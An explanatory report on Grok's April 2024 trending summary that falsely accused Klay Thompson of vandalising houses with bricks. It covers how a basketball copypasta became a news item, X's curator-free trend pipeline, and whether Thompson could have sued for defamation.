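# Grok's false report that Klay Thompson vandalized houses with bricks (April 2024)

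## What did Grok report about Klay Thompson, and how did the story spread?

On the night of 16 April 2024, the AI model Grok published a false news item about the basketball player Klay Thompson. According to the item, Thompson had been accused of vandalizing houses in Sacramento, California, with bricks, and the authorities were investigating. No such crime had taken place. Thompson had played very badly in Sacramento that evening, and users of the social network X were joking that his "bricks", basketball slang for badly missed shots, had come through their windows.

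Grok is a model and chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2024, Musk's social network X, formerly called Twitter, offered it to paying subscribers. Early that April, according to the business news site Quartz, X began testing a feature in which Grok used users' latest posts to write a headline and a one-paragraph explanation for breaking news. These trending summaries appeared on X's Explore page without any user asking for them. The item about Thompson was one of these summaries, and it appeared when the feature was at most about two weeks old.

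Thompson had won four championships with the Golden State Warriors in the NBA, the main professional basketball league in the United States. He was famous for his shooting, and he and his teammate Stephen Curry were nicknamed "the Splash Brothers". In basketball, a "brick" is a shot that misses badly, typically one that bounces off the rim or backboard, and a player who keeps missing is "throwing bricks".

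### The game and the joke

Grok's report followed a play-in game between the Warriors and the Sacramento Kings, part of the short tournament that settles the last places in the NBA playoffs. The teams were ninth and tenth in their conference, and the loser would be eliminated. Sacramento won 118–94 at home. Thompson missed all ten of his shots, including six three-pointers, and finished without a point for the first time since his rookie season, 2011–12, as NBC Sports Bay Area's *Klay goes scoreless for first time since rookie year* noted. According to a Sporting News explainer, copied on file-hippo.netlify.app (2024), he played 32 minutes, and only 19 players before him had taken at least ten shots in at least 30 minutes of an NBA game without scoring.

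Fans had other reasons to criticize Thompson. He was 34, his contract was running out, and many people expected this to be his last game for the team. It was his last, according to KQED's *Klay Thompson Will Leave Warriors and Join the Dallas Mavericks*.

The vandalism joke seems to have started with satire accounts. Sportskeeda (2024) wrote that several of them began to "report" Thompson for vandalism on the Tuesday of the game, and that this prompted X's AI to accuse him. Overtime Heroics' *Klay Thompson Slammed by Twitter AI for Alleged Vandalism on Court* (2024) gives the same order of events.

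Users also shared a copypasta, a block of text that many people copy and post as a running joke. Downer (2024) reproduced it in full in *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal*, an article for the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme. The narrator assures everybody that they are "ok" after bricks vandalized their house. Once their hands stop shaking, they call the sheriff, and officers arrive quickly. The window is gone, and the police ask whether the narrator knows who did it. The narrator says yes, "it was Klay Thompson".

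People apparently posted many copies of the text, though Downer gives no count. The Sporting News explainer shows one from an account called LakeShowYo, dated 17 April. It may have been posted late on 16 April Sacramento time, when it was already 17 April on the East Coast. The coverage does not identify who first wrote the text.

### The news item beside the joke

PC Gamer's *Twitter users have been confusing Elon Musk's Grok AI with fake news* (2024) gives Grok's headline as "Klay Thompson Accused in Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree". Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* reproduced the five-sentence paragraph beneath it in case Musk had it corrected or deleted. Italiano's *Twitter’s Latest Broken Feature, An AI-Powered Trending Tab, Accuses Klay Thompson* has the same wording apart from a typo, so there is little doubt about what Grok wrote. The table compares Grok's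 claims with the copypasta.

| Claim in Grok's summary | Counterpart in the copypasta |
|---|---|
| Thompson is the accused | Present: the narrator names Thompson to the police |
| Bricks damaged the houses | Present: "My house was vandalized by bricks" |
| The bricks shattered windows | Present: "My window was gone" |
| "Several individuals" reported damage to "multiple houses" | One narrator and one house, but many users posted the text |
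| Authorities are investigating | Nearly present: officers respond and ask who did it |
| It happened in Sacramento | Absent: no city, though the game was there |
| The community is "shaken" | Absent: only the narrator's hands shake |
| Nobody reported injuries | Absent as a general claim: the narrator is "ok" |
| The motive is unclear | Absent |
| Thompson has issued no statement | Absent |

Misread slang, which most of the coverage blames, is at best half of the explanation for Grok's story. Engadget said that Grok had seen posts about a player "shooting bricks" and taken the words literally, and Gizmodo Australia likewise blamed a reference that Grok failed to understand. But the copypasta itself describes literal bricks breaking a window and police coming to the house, so a reader who had never watched a basketball game would take from it roughly the story that Grok published. Knowing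 the slang explains why the text is funny and gives the reader a strong hint that it is a joke. Downer comes closer than the others by saying that Grok missed both the meaning of "brick" and the fact that the posts were a joke, though the second mistake would have been enough to produce the story.

Fans made up the broken windows, although The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) listed them, along with the investigation, among the details that Grok had made up. The fans' joke also included the police, but Grok expanded their role. In the joke, officers answer one call and ask one question, while in Grok's summary "authorities" are investigating a series of claims. Grok may have reported multiple houses because each user who pasted the text appeared to be another resident with a broken window.

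The coverage does not establish which posts Grok drew on. The argument that it used the copypasta rests on the similarity between the two texts. Both include a house, bricks, a missing window and the police, with Thompson named as the culprit. Chance, or a loose reading of ordinary complaints about his shooting, is unlikely to explain so many shared details.

Most of what Grok added is in the last three sentences of its summary, where it reported a shaken community, no injuries, an unclear motive and no comment yet from the suspect. These details are standard in local crime reports. The first two may come loosely from the joke, whose narrator has shaking hands but is unhurt, while the other two have no counterpart in it. Together they made a first-person joke read like a news report. Anybody who follows basketball understands the copypasta when they reach the punchline in its last line. The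 summary leaves out the punchline, names Thompson in its first sentence and keeps the even tone of a reporter waiting for more information.

Grok also worded the accusation cautiously, writing that Thompson "has been accused" and calling the vandalism "alleged", without stating outright that he threw anything. But it stated as fact that residents had reported damage and that authorities were investigating, and both claims were false. Its remark that Thompson had not issued a statement was accurate.

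### Two routes to an audience

The story first reached readers on X, where it was fifth on the trending list when Engadget wrote about it the day after the game. The Decoder also reports fifth place, but it prints Engadget's screenshot, so it is probably not an independent observation. How long the item stayed there is unknown. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183* (2025) says it was fifth "briefly", but the Engadget article, the only report attached to the entry, gives no basis for that word.

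This first audience was limited because, according to Quartz, Grok's summaries had replaced the ordinary trending section only for paying users. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse*, about an earlier error that month, also described the headlines as visible to Grok subscribers. PC Gamer reported that X had recently expanded this group by opening Grok to all premium users. No figure has turned up for how many of them saw or opened the item about Thompson.

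Everyone else relied on screenshots. NBACentral, a basketball news aggregator, posted one on 17 April with the caption "Twitter's AI accuses Klay Thompson of vandalism" and a woozy-face emoji. The account Culture Crave posted its own the same day and explained that the accusation came from the site's new AI-powered trending tab, after a night when Thompson shot 0 for 10. The captions matter for judging the harm. Subscribers who found the item on the Explore page saw a news headline, with a small-print warning that Grok can make mistakes. People who saw it through either account's post learned right away that an AI had written it, and Culture Crave's caption also explained why it was funny.

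Fans continued the joke in their replies. "This was not Ai. This actually happened," one wrote under NBACentral's post. Another, quoted in a different Sportskeeda article, reposted the copypasta but moved the scene to San Francisco and added "in the play-in" at the end. A third claimed that a roof in Nigeria had been damaged. Fans also joked that ten missed shots amounted to a thousand bricks. A few users told the others to leave Thompson alone and remember what he had been in his prime.

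One user had a different confusion and asked in a reply whether the post came from "NBA Centel", a parody account that looks almost identical to NBACentral and regularly fools people with invented headlines. The user doubted that X's AI could really have published the story, and did not ask whether Thompson had thrown bricks at houses.

X's small print asked readers to verify Grok's outputs, and Engadget reported that fans responded with posts sarcastically vouching for the story. PC Gamer described users who reposted the item and claimed to be victims too. Grok was writing its summaries from posts on the same network, and each of these jokes, read literally, would look like another witness account. At least one user saw this problem and, in a 17 April post addressed to Musk, asked him to tell Grok "that i'm just joking". The coverage does not establish whether any of the jokes fed back into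 the item or helped to keep it on the trending list.

None of the replies that reporters quoted came from someone who believed the accusation. This is weak evidence about the audience as a whole, because sports and technology writers were looking for funny replies, and a subscriber who glanced at the headline without replying would have left no record. It is consistent with how most non-subscribers would have encountered the story.

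### How long it stayed up, and who responded

The press picked up the story within hours. Downer's article is time-stamped 11:35 a.m. Eastern on 17 April, and Engadget, Overtime Heroics and others published around the same time. On 20 April, The Decoder added the case to an article about Grok's earlier errors that it had first published five days before. Nearly a year later, in 2025, Columbia Journalism Review included the Thompson story in a short list of false stories that X's tab had generated and promoted, and said it appeared to be based on a joke.

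Downer's time stamp is also the last time Grok's story is known to have been up. Downer wrote that it was still there even though many users had already pointed out the error in widely shared posts. If it first appeared on the night of the game, as Downer also wrote, it stayed up through the night and most of the morning on the East Coast. It is not clear from the coverage when the story came down, or whether somebody at X removed it or it dropped off the list as users moved on to other topics.

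Thompson had not commented on the false report when PC Gamer covered it, and searches found no later comment from him. They also found no correction, apology or explanation from Musk, X or xAI. After the game, Curry and the Warriors' coach, Steve Kerr, spoke to the press about basketball. Curry defended Thompson over one bad night, and Kerr said the team wanted him back.

Two public registers of AI failures have since added the episode. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms and near-harms, added it on 22 August 2025, sixteen months after the event. Its entry lists X's users, NBA fans, Thompson and the Warriors as allegedly harmed, and repeats the explanation that Grok misread slang.

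The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other register, a monitor that automatically collects such cases from the news. Its AI-written entry, OECD's *Grok AI Spreads False Vandalism Accusation Against NBA Star Klay Thompson*, contradicts itself. It lists harm to reputation among the effects, then notes that the article behind it reports no real-world harm or consequences. The second statement is better supported. An accusation like this could damage a person's name, but neither register cites a sponsor, employer or reader who thought worse of Thompson because of it.

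## Why did X's system publish a joke as news?

In April 2024 Grok was doing a job that human editors had done until late 2022. X's software detected that many people were posting about the same subject, and Grok wrote a news item to explain why. X's public descriptions of its trends don't mention any step where a person or a program checks whether the people posting are serious.

### From editors to Grok

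Twitter's trends were originally just a list of words and phrases, and users often could not tell what they referred to. In *Adding more context to trends* (2020), Twitter counted over half a million tweets in one year asking "why is this trending?" It said that algorithms and a team of curators would together pick a representative tweet to pin to some trends. The curators would also write short descriptions, following guidelines and giving clear sources. Headlines and descriptions went live later in September 2020, according to Business Insider India's *Top Twitter trends will be explained with headlines and descriptions*. A year later, Twitter brought in the news agencies AP and Reuters to help, according to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024).

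Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off half its workforce in early November. Reuters' *Twitter lays off staff as Musk blames activists* (2022) cited staff tweets that listed content curation among the gutted teams. That team had been responsible for trend descriptions, according to Popular Science's *Elon Musk is axing entire departments at Twitter*, and the descriptions soon disappeared from the site.

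X brought back written explanations on 4 April 2024, when it began rolling out the new Explore page, which showed Grok's summaries above a selection of users' posts. Mashable reported that Musk had not rehired the curators or replaced them with other editors.

This meant that a mistake could put a false claim about a person in a headline. The software that compiled the trending list did not need to check whether the posts behind a name were true, because listing a name accuses nobody. A curator used to decide what a trend meant before Twitter published a sentence about it, but on the new page Grok made that decision.

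### From a burst of posts to a headline

Mashable worked out the process from a false story on the new page's first day, headlined "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles". Iran had not attacked Tel Aviv, but the story was plausible because Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week and killed two generals.

The topic seems to have started trending when many accounts with blue check marks, which come with a paid X Premium subscription, pasted the same false claim. X's software apparently classified the burst of posts as a developing story and created an Explore page for it. Posts from these accounts filled the page, along with an unverified video of explosions. Grok then wrote a headline and an official-sounding description of the attack. Mashable could see the posts and the finished page but inferred the steps in between.

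The table applies this reconstruction to the Thompson story and separates what X has confirmed from what outsiders have inferred.

| Step | Confirmed by X | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Many users post about one subject | Every trend starts with posts | The vandalism jokes, and not only talk about the game, fed the Thompson item |
| Software detects a trend | It extracts phrases, counts them and scores them | The April 2024 page used this same procedure |
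| Software selects posts | Nothing specific to April 2024 | Grok read the posts that appeared under its summary |
| Grok writes a headline and paragraph | Grok's role, in the small print; in May 2024, that it summarizes posts | The instructions that Grok received |
| The item goes live | Nothing | No editor read it first |

X has explained the detection step best. According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, an undated help page that does not mention Grok, software splits posts into phrases, often the names of people, places or organizations. It filters out spam, curse words and posts from accounts with little credibility, such as new ones with few followers. It counts how often each remaining phrase appears over various periods and turns the counts into a score. Machine-learning models that learn from users' clicks then rank the trends to maximize engagement. X also mentions a "health score"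 for trends without defining it, and describes no check on whether a claim is true.

On another help page, X still says that it manually monitors trends and adds context to them. The same page describes precautions for the 2020 US election, so the claim probably dates from when the company still had curators. If employees were monitoring trends in April 2024, they left the Thompson story up until at least the following morning.

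It is unclear how much complaints from readers could have done. X tells users that they can influence the trends shown across the site by reporting one as "harmful or spammy", but the only specific effect the same page gives for a report is to hide the trend from the person who made it. The page's engineering section lists both blocks and clicks among the feedback that X collects for analysis and for training its models. Clicks train the ranking models, so if this description applied to Grok's stories, a fan who opened the Thompson item to laugh at it may have helped it rank higher.

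### Why a copypasta gets through

The system probably worked correctly as a trend detector on the night of the game, since Thompson was a popular subject on X. He was trending because he had missed all ten of his shots and people were making fun of him, but Grok reported the content of the joke as the reason.

A copypasta, a text that users copy and repost, can easily make one joke look like many separate reports. If 300 fans paste the same text about their broken windows, a program that counts phrases registers 300 posts that name Klay Thompson, and a model that takes the posts literally treats them as complaints from 300 residents. But one fan made up the text and the other 299 copied it, so the number of posts doesn't make the story more credible. Real victims of a vandalism spree would describe it in different words, so the exact repetition should have counted against the story.

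X's filters are meant to remove bots, spam and throwaway accounts, but a basketball fan with an old account and many followers looks credible. Repeated text alone evidently did not stop a story, since the posts about Iran were also copies. The people behind those posts were spreading a falsehood and could earn money from the attention. The basketball fans were not trying to deceive anybody, but a system that counts and summarizes posts would treat both groups the same way.

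Two other stories from that April show that the problem went beyond copied text. Robison (2024) reported in *Elon Musk wants to make Grok AI an option* that, after an earthquake shook New York, the trending tab presented jokes about Mayor Eric Adams sending 1,000 police officers to the Earth's core as real news. The Decoder describes another version of the joke, in which thousands of officers would go into the subway to shoot the earthquake before it could happen again. Readers needed no knowledge of slang or local custom to see that either version was impossible, and a simple plausibility check should have caught it. The accusation against Thompson was much harder to rule out that way, because people do sometimes throw bricks through windows.

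The second story followed the solar eclipse of 8 April, eight days before Thompson's game. Grok's headline was "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". Gizmodo's examples show that the jokes behind it were worded differently. The comedian Michael Ian Black asked, in capitals and with an expletive, what was happening to the sun, while another user remarked that something was going on with it. Many people making the same joke in their own words was apparently enough to produce the story. Astronomers had predicted the eclipse long in advance and millions of people had gone out to watch it, yet Grok's summary presented it as a mystery. Grok seems to have relied on the posts even where they contradicted common knowledge.

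The eclipse story also helps explain the invented details about Thompson. Grok wrote that the sun's behavior had caused "widespread concern and confusion" and that there had been "no official statement or explanation from scientific authorities". Eight days later it described a shaken community and a suspect who had not issued a statement. The two stories have only their news-report form in common, so these details probably came from that form. A language model learns from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which, so it readily produces such stock phrases when writing a news report. This remains an inference because X has not published the instructions it gave Grok, but the repetition is hard to explain otherwise.

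The product's design deserves at least as much blame as the model. The system turned whatever was popular into a news report, and as far as X has disclosed, Grok had no option to answer that a trend was just a joke. Gizmodo put nearly all the blame on the model, concluding from the eclipse story that generative AI only remixes words and that such errors would continue unless large numbers of people corrected them behind the scenes. The coverage includes no test in which someone showed the April 2024 version of Grok the copypasta and asked whether it was serious, so it is unknown whether the model could recognize the joke. By the time of Thompson's game, the press had publicized three similar failures, which would matter to any legal argument about fault.

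### News from posts alone

About two and a half weeks after the Thompson story, Musk described the design in emails to the technology newsletter Big Technology. Its writer had noticed that Grok summarized a Time article about Donald Trump's possible second term without linking to it. According to Big Technology's *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*, Musk replied that Grok did not look at the text of articles. "It's summarizing what people say on X," he wrote, and it sometimes analyzed tens of thousands of posts for a single summary. Igor Babuschkin, a member of xAI's technical staff, said his team was working on "making Grok understand the news purely from what is posted on X". The reliance on users' posts was therefore deliberate, and the company kept it after the Thompson error.

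Musk's reasons were that a summary could change as new information came in and could combine the news with people's reactions to it. He said the goal was "maximally accurate and timely information", with citations to the most significant sources, and conceded that Grok needed to get better at displaying relevant posts. Ben Smith, the editor-in-chief of the news site Semafor, told Big Technology that he used to come to Twitter for news and commentary. The newsletter also suggested that using only posts might keep X at some distance from the copyright lawsuits newspapers were bringing against AI companies, an advantage Musk did not mention. Danielle Coffey, who heads a trade group for news publishers, called the approach "a bit too cute by half".

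Other objections concerned accuracy. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok Will Get All Its News From X* pointed to the sarcasm and misinformation on the network, citing the Thompson headline, and questioned whether Grok could accurately cite articles it had never read. Social Media Today wrote that the method worked only if the posts were accurate and Grok interpreted them correctly. The posts behind the Iran story were inaccurate, and in the Thompson story Grok took jokes literally. The same article warned that summaries without links would give news publishers less reason to post on X. If publishers left, Grok would lose some of its most reliable material.

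The rule against reading articles explains less of the Thompson error than these objections suggest. X was full of posts about the game, and a reasonable sample of them would have shown that Thompson had missed ten shots, so Grok had access to the material for a correct summary. Looking for articles could still have helped. If the police had been investigating a four-time NBA champion for smashing windows, reporters would have covered it within hours, so finding no articles would have been a strong warning. The system could have run nearly the same test on posts alone by checking whether any police department or news organization was among the accounts telling the story.

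### "Stories on X" and later versions

On 3 May 2024, X's engineering account announced "Stories on X, powered by Grok AI" for Premium subscribers on the web, iPhones and iPads. Voicebot.ai's *Grok AI Starts Summarizing News for X Stories Feature* reproduces the post. According to Gulf News' *Elon Musk's X to summarize news events using Grok AI*, the feature's news summaries still drew on users' posts rather than outside articles and cited no news outlets at launch.

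The announcement is also relevant to a disagreement about who could see the summaries in April. Mashable wrote that X had promoted the Iran story to its "entire user base", because Explore stories now appeared in a sidebar on the home page. Its evidence for the sidebar was a screenshot from a broadcast by the streamer Hasan Piker, which proves only that his account displayed the headline. Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk’s Attempt at AI-Generated News* agrees with Quartz that the summaries were being tested with paying users.

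The evidence better supports the view that only paying users had the summaries. X announced in May that they were "now available for Premium subscribers", which it probably would not have done if everyone had already had them for a month. Some people did have them before the announcement, since the reviewer in Maginative's *X Introduces AI-Powered News Summaries with Grok* had been using the feature for two weeks. Mashable may have assumed that everyone who got the new page layout also got Grok's text. X has not confirmed who had access.

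In February 2025, Columbia Journalism Review described a tab of Grok summaries that were still based on popular posts. It mentioned another false story the feature had produced, which said that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had been ejected from the government. The magazine also tested Grok's chatbot on quotations from 200 news articles. The newest model, Grok-3, identified the right article only 21 percent of the time, and more than half of its links led to error pages. The chatbot is a different product from the summaries, but the result does not suggest that xAI had solved the citation problem Babuschkin said it was working on.

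By November 2025 X was offering the stories to outside developers as data. X's technical documentation, *Search News*, defines a news item as "An AI generated news story". A sample item, which X last updated on 17 November 2025, covers a 30 percent fall in Nebius's share price. It combines revenue figures and analysts' price targets with a statement that X users see a buying opportunity, the mixture of news and commentary that Musk had described. The sample lists ten posts but does not show whether Grok read only those. The disclaimer no longer called Grok "an early feature", and it now told readers that the story was a summary of posts on X and might evolve.

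Grok probably still writes these summaries in late 2026, and probably still from posts, but the latest dated evidence from X is about a year old. None of the documentation mentions a check for jokes. Grok's replies to users who ask it to verify a post are a separate feature with similar weaknesses. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* found contradictory verdicts on a single fake video in June 2025. The following March, *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) still warned against relying on Grok for breaking news.

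## Could Thompson have won a defamation case in the United States?

Thompson would probably have lost. Grok's summary was false, named him and linked him to a crime. But as a famous athlete he would also have had to prove that somebody responsible for the story knew it was false or seriously doubted it, and no public evidence shows that anyone at X or xAI did.

Searches found no lawsuit by Thompson over the story, and it is now almost certainly too late to file one. California, where he played in April 2024, allows one year from publication to sue for defamation, so the deadline there passed in mid-April 2025. A few states, including Massachusetts, allow three years, and in *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine* (1984) the Supreme Court let a plaintiff sue in New Hampshire after the deadline had passed in every other state. Thompson could in theory sue in one of the three-year states until April 2027,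 but a judge might well apply California's limit.

### The joke and the accusation

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to others, that harms the reputation of the person it is about. States divide this into elements in slightly different ways. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court opinion about false statements by Google's chatbots, lists five: the statement must be defamatory, reach a third party, refer to the plaintiff, be one the third party would understand as defamatory, and cause injury. The plaintiff must also show that the publisher was at fault.

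Thompson could easily have shown that the story was about him and that it was damaging on its face, since it described him as a suspect in a crime. He could also have easily proved publication. Robby Starbuck, the activist and filmmaker who sued in the Delaware case, had to show that other people had received a chatbot's private answers. He relied partly on the chatbot's statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. X, by contrast, put the Thompson story on a page for its subscribers. As Adams noted, courts presume that somebody has read an article in a periodical, and they would probably presume the same here.

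The fans had also written, falsely, that Thompson broke their windows, but they were safe from a defamation claim because a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court threw out a damages award to the preacher Jerry Falwell over a parody advertisement that the jury had found nobody could reasonably believe. The fans' posts were a similarly obvious joke, at least to basketball fans on the night of the game.

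Grok's summary repeated the accusation but left out nearly everything that marked it as a joke. X could have argued that courts read a statement in context, and that the context included the users' posts directly below the summary, where anyone who scrolled down would have seen people joking about basketball. That argument is fair, but it doesn't address readers who saw only the headline, and readers who took the summary seriously might have mistaken some of the posts for complaints from other victims. The story was odd but possible, so a judge would probably have let a jury decide whether readers would have taken it as fact.

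Grok's phrase "has been accused of" would not have been a defense for X. Under a long-standing rule of defamation law, people who repeat an accusation are generally as responsible for it as those who made it. The exception for fair reports of official proceedings, such as trials and police investigations, would not have applied because there was no investigation. Several of the 22 statements in Starbuck's complaint have the same form, such as that he "had been accused of" sexual assault. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide whether the phrasing mattered.

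### Whose state of mind counts?

Thompson's main obstacle would have been proving fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that extended it, public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and it doesn't require ill will. As a four-time champion with a famous nickname, Thompson is probably a public figure for all purposes, though his lawyers might have argued that he was one only for basketball and so needed to prove only carelessness for a story about vandalism.

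Grok itself cannot have the state of mind that actual malice requires. The preprint *Defamation by AI* argues that algorithms can neither know that something is false nor act recklessly, and proposes examining the people behind them instead. The legal scholar Dan Burk goes further in an article on Grimmelmann's reading list in *AI and Defamation*, arguing that AI output does not have enough meaning to be defamatory at all. That is hard to accept for a trending summary, because readers understand it the same way whether a person or a program wrote it.

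A company has no mind either, so a plaintiff suing one must ultimately show actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, as Adams explained. Tenzer, in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is optimistic about plaintiffs' chances because people and companies create and curate the systems. But apparently nobody chose, wrote or read the Thompson story before it went live, so his lawyers would have had to look for fault earlier, when X built and launched the feature, or later, when people began to complain.

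### What the staff knew

After the press coverage of Grok's earlier false stories, employees must have known that the feature could publish nonsense, but the law requires more specific knowledge. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, set out the leading theory of AI libel in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a Volokh Conspiracy post adapted from that article, he says he thinks a company is very unlikely to know when designing its program that it will defame a particular person. A Georgia judge took a similar view in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ruling for OpenAI after finding no evidence that anyone there could have known the output in question was probably false.

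Thompson's lawyers could have replied that X chose not to know. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), an unrelated case, the Supreme Court wrote that a jury may find recklessness when a publisher relies entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call. Posts from strangers are not much more reliable than such a call. In March 2026, a federal judge in California rejected a comparable excuse in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about scam advertisements on Facebook. Meta said that software had reviewed the ads, but the judge answered that Meta had decided to use the software and could not now "claim it had no idea what was going on".

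Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) objected that the judge had not seriously examined when a machine "knows" something, or whether handing a job to software amounts to willful blindness. The ruling also concerned aiding fraud, while *St. Amant* requires that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the truth of a statement. The earlier errors would probably not have been enough unless internal messages showed that someone expected Grok to accuse real people of crimes and launched it anyway.

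### Leaving the story up

Thompson's best argument would have been that X kept the story online after learning it was false. Volokh compares AI companies to bookstores. A bookseller who doesn't know that a book is libelous is not liable for stocking it, but becomes liable by continuing to sell it after finding out. Property owners can likewise become liable for other people's libelous messages if they knowingly leave them up. The cases Volokh cites include *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California case over a message about a woman that appeared on the wall of a tavern's washroom.

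Volokh proposes that once a company has notice of a falsehood, it should have to take reasonable steps to stop its program from repeating it. This is technically difficult for a chatbot because the same accusation can return in different words, and a filter will miss some versions and block some harmless answers, as he concedes. X had a much easier task with Thompson because it only needed to delete one item from one page.

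However, there is little evidence that anyone who could remove the story had been told it was false. Users corrected it publicly, and one addressed Musk, but that doesn't prove that anyone able to remove it read their posts. There is no sign that Thompson, his agent or a lawyer wrote to X. If the story disappeared soon after the morning of 17 April, a jury might also have found that X acted quickly enough.

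Starbuck had given Google far more warning, according to his complaint. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote the following February that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The statements he sued over began two days after the second notice and included invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record.

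On 24 July 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. She reasoned that the notices might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for policing the output, who might then have done nothing. At this stage, Delaware courts require only that such a chain of events be possible, a lower standard than the federal courts' "plausible". Adams also declined to rule out that Google's AI had told the truth when it described itself as deliberately biased against Starbuck. She did not find that Google had defamed him, and he will still have to prove the facts she assumed. The case can now go to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

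Thompson might have got past the same stage in Delaware by pointing to the posts from 17 April. California would have been harder because its law against suits that chill public debate lets a defendant ask for early dismissal of claims over speech on matters of public interest. The plaintiff must then produce evidence that he could win, and he pays the defendant's legal fees if he fails. He usually has to do this before seeing the company's internal messages, and Thompson's case would have depended entirely on those messages.

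A second suit against Google, by the author and former FBI operative James Keene, also relies on repeated notice. Keene says Google's search summaries called him a murderer serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He alleges that he first complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologized, and that false summaries kept appearing until late September 2026. If that is true, Google had sixteen months to act, while the record for Thompson covers less than a day.

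### Careless design

Thompson had good evidence of careless design, since X had kept an apparently unchecked feature running after repeated failures. But a public figure cannot win a defamation case by proving carelessness alone. Volokh thinks private people should be able to sue AI companies for negligence on facts like these. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he recommends the law on defective products as an analogy. A court would then ask whether a safer design was feasible. It probably was here, since a simple check of who was posting could have caught the error.

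Thompson probably could not have avoided the actual malice rule by suing over Grok as a defective product. Some plaintiffs in other AI cases have taken this approach, which the Free Speech Center explains can make a developer liable without proof of traditional fault. But in the Falwell case, the Supreme Court refused to let a public figure avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress instead of libel.

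Bad design could still have supported a claim of actual malice if X had left out a check to avoid learning the truth. Volokh cites a case in which a newspaper was offered tapes that could have cleared the plaintiff, but nobody there listened to them. Leaving out a check to launch quickly or to avoid paying editors is not the same as trying to avoid the truth.

Volokh himself lists several drawbacks even to the negligence theory for private plaintiffs. Judges and juries would have to evaluate technical claims about which designs are feasible, and companies would face many more lawsuits, including bad ones. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) also describes many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model generates, although it opposes giving AI blanket immunity. In Thompson's case, prevention would probably have taken little effort.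 X was publishing a limited number of stories that it had chosen to show its subscribers, so an editor could have read them, which nobody could do for every private chatbot answer.

### Users' information or Grok's?

X would have had another defense in Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Because of this statute, Thompson could not have sued X over the fans' own posts, even if they had been serious. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists three conditions for the protection: the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as publisher or speaker, and the information came from another "information content provider". X clearly met the first two. The third is difficult because the statute defines a content provider as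 anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one text can have several providers.

X would have argued that the fans provided the story and Grok only summarized it. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who criticize the Bouck ruling, argue more generally that a generative tool's output depends on what users put in, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the content is lawful. Grok likewise would have summarized posts about anybody, not just Thompson.

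The opposing argument is that Grok wrote and published new sentences of its own. During Supreme Court oral arguments in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI can produce content that goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that Section 230 would not cover it, GZERO Media reported. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, also thinks it does not protect chatbots. But X could use Gorsuch's remark in its defense, since a summary could be described as digesting content.

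By April 2024, no court had settled whether Section 230 protects a platform from liability for text that its own AI generates. Two rulings that one judge issued on the same day in March 2026 suggest what the answer might be. In *Bouck*, scammers gave Meta's advertising tool their message, and the tool allegedly added text and images. The judge refused to apply Section 230 because the new language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread similar ads, and the judge found Meta immune. By the same logic, Section 230 would protect X for detecting the trend and displaying the jokes, but not for the text that Grok added. *Bouck* is a weak precedent, however, because the judge dismissed the case in June after finding that federal securities law barred the claims.

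A court would need to consider the details Grok copied separately from those it added. X's claim to immunity was strongest for the details fans had supplied, including Thompson's name and the broken windows. Most of Grok's additions, such as the unclear motive, were harmless by themselves, but the claim that authorities were investigating reports from several residents could seriously hurt Thompson. An article in the Daily Journal argues that immunity should fail when the false information did not exist in any form before a chatbot published it. The claim about an investigation only partly meets that test, because the joke already included officers asking who was responsible.

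Grok's most important change was to turn a joke into a news report, and sorting the details this way misses it. The federal appeals court that covers California discussed similar editing in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). It wrote that a website keeps its immunity if it trims a user's message or corrects the spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal artwork. Removing the humor from the copypasta similarly made a harmless text defamatory. This is the best argument against immunity for the summary as a whole, and it would probably have succeeded.

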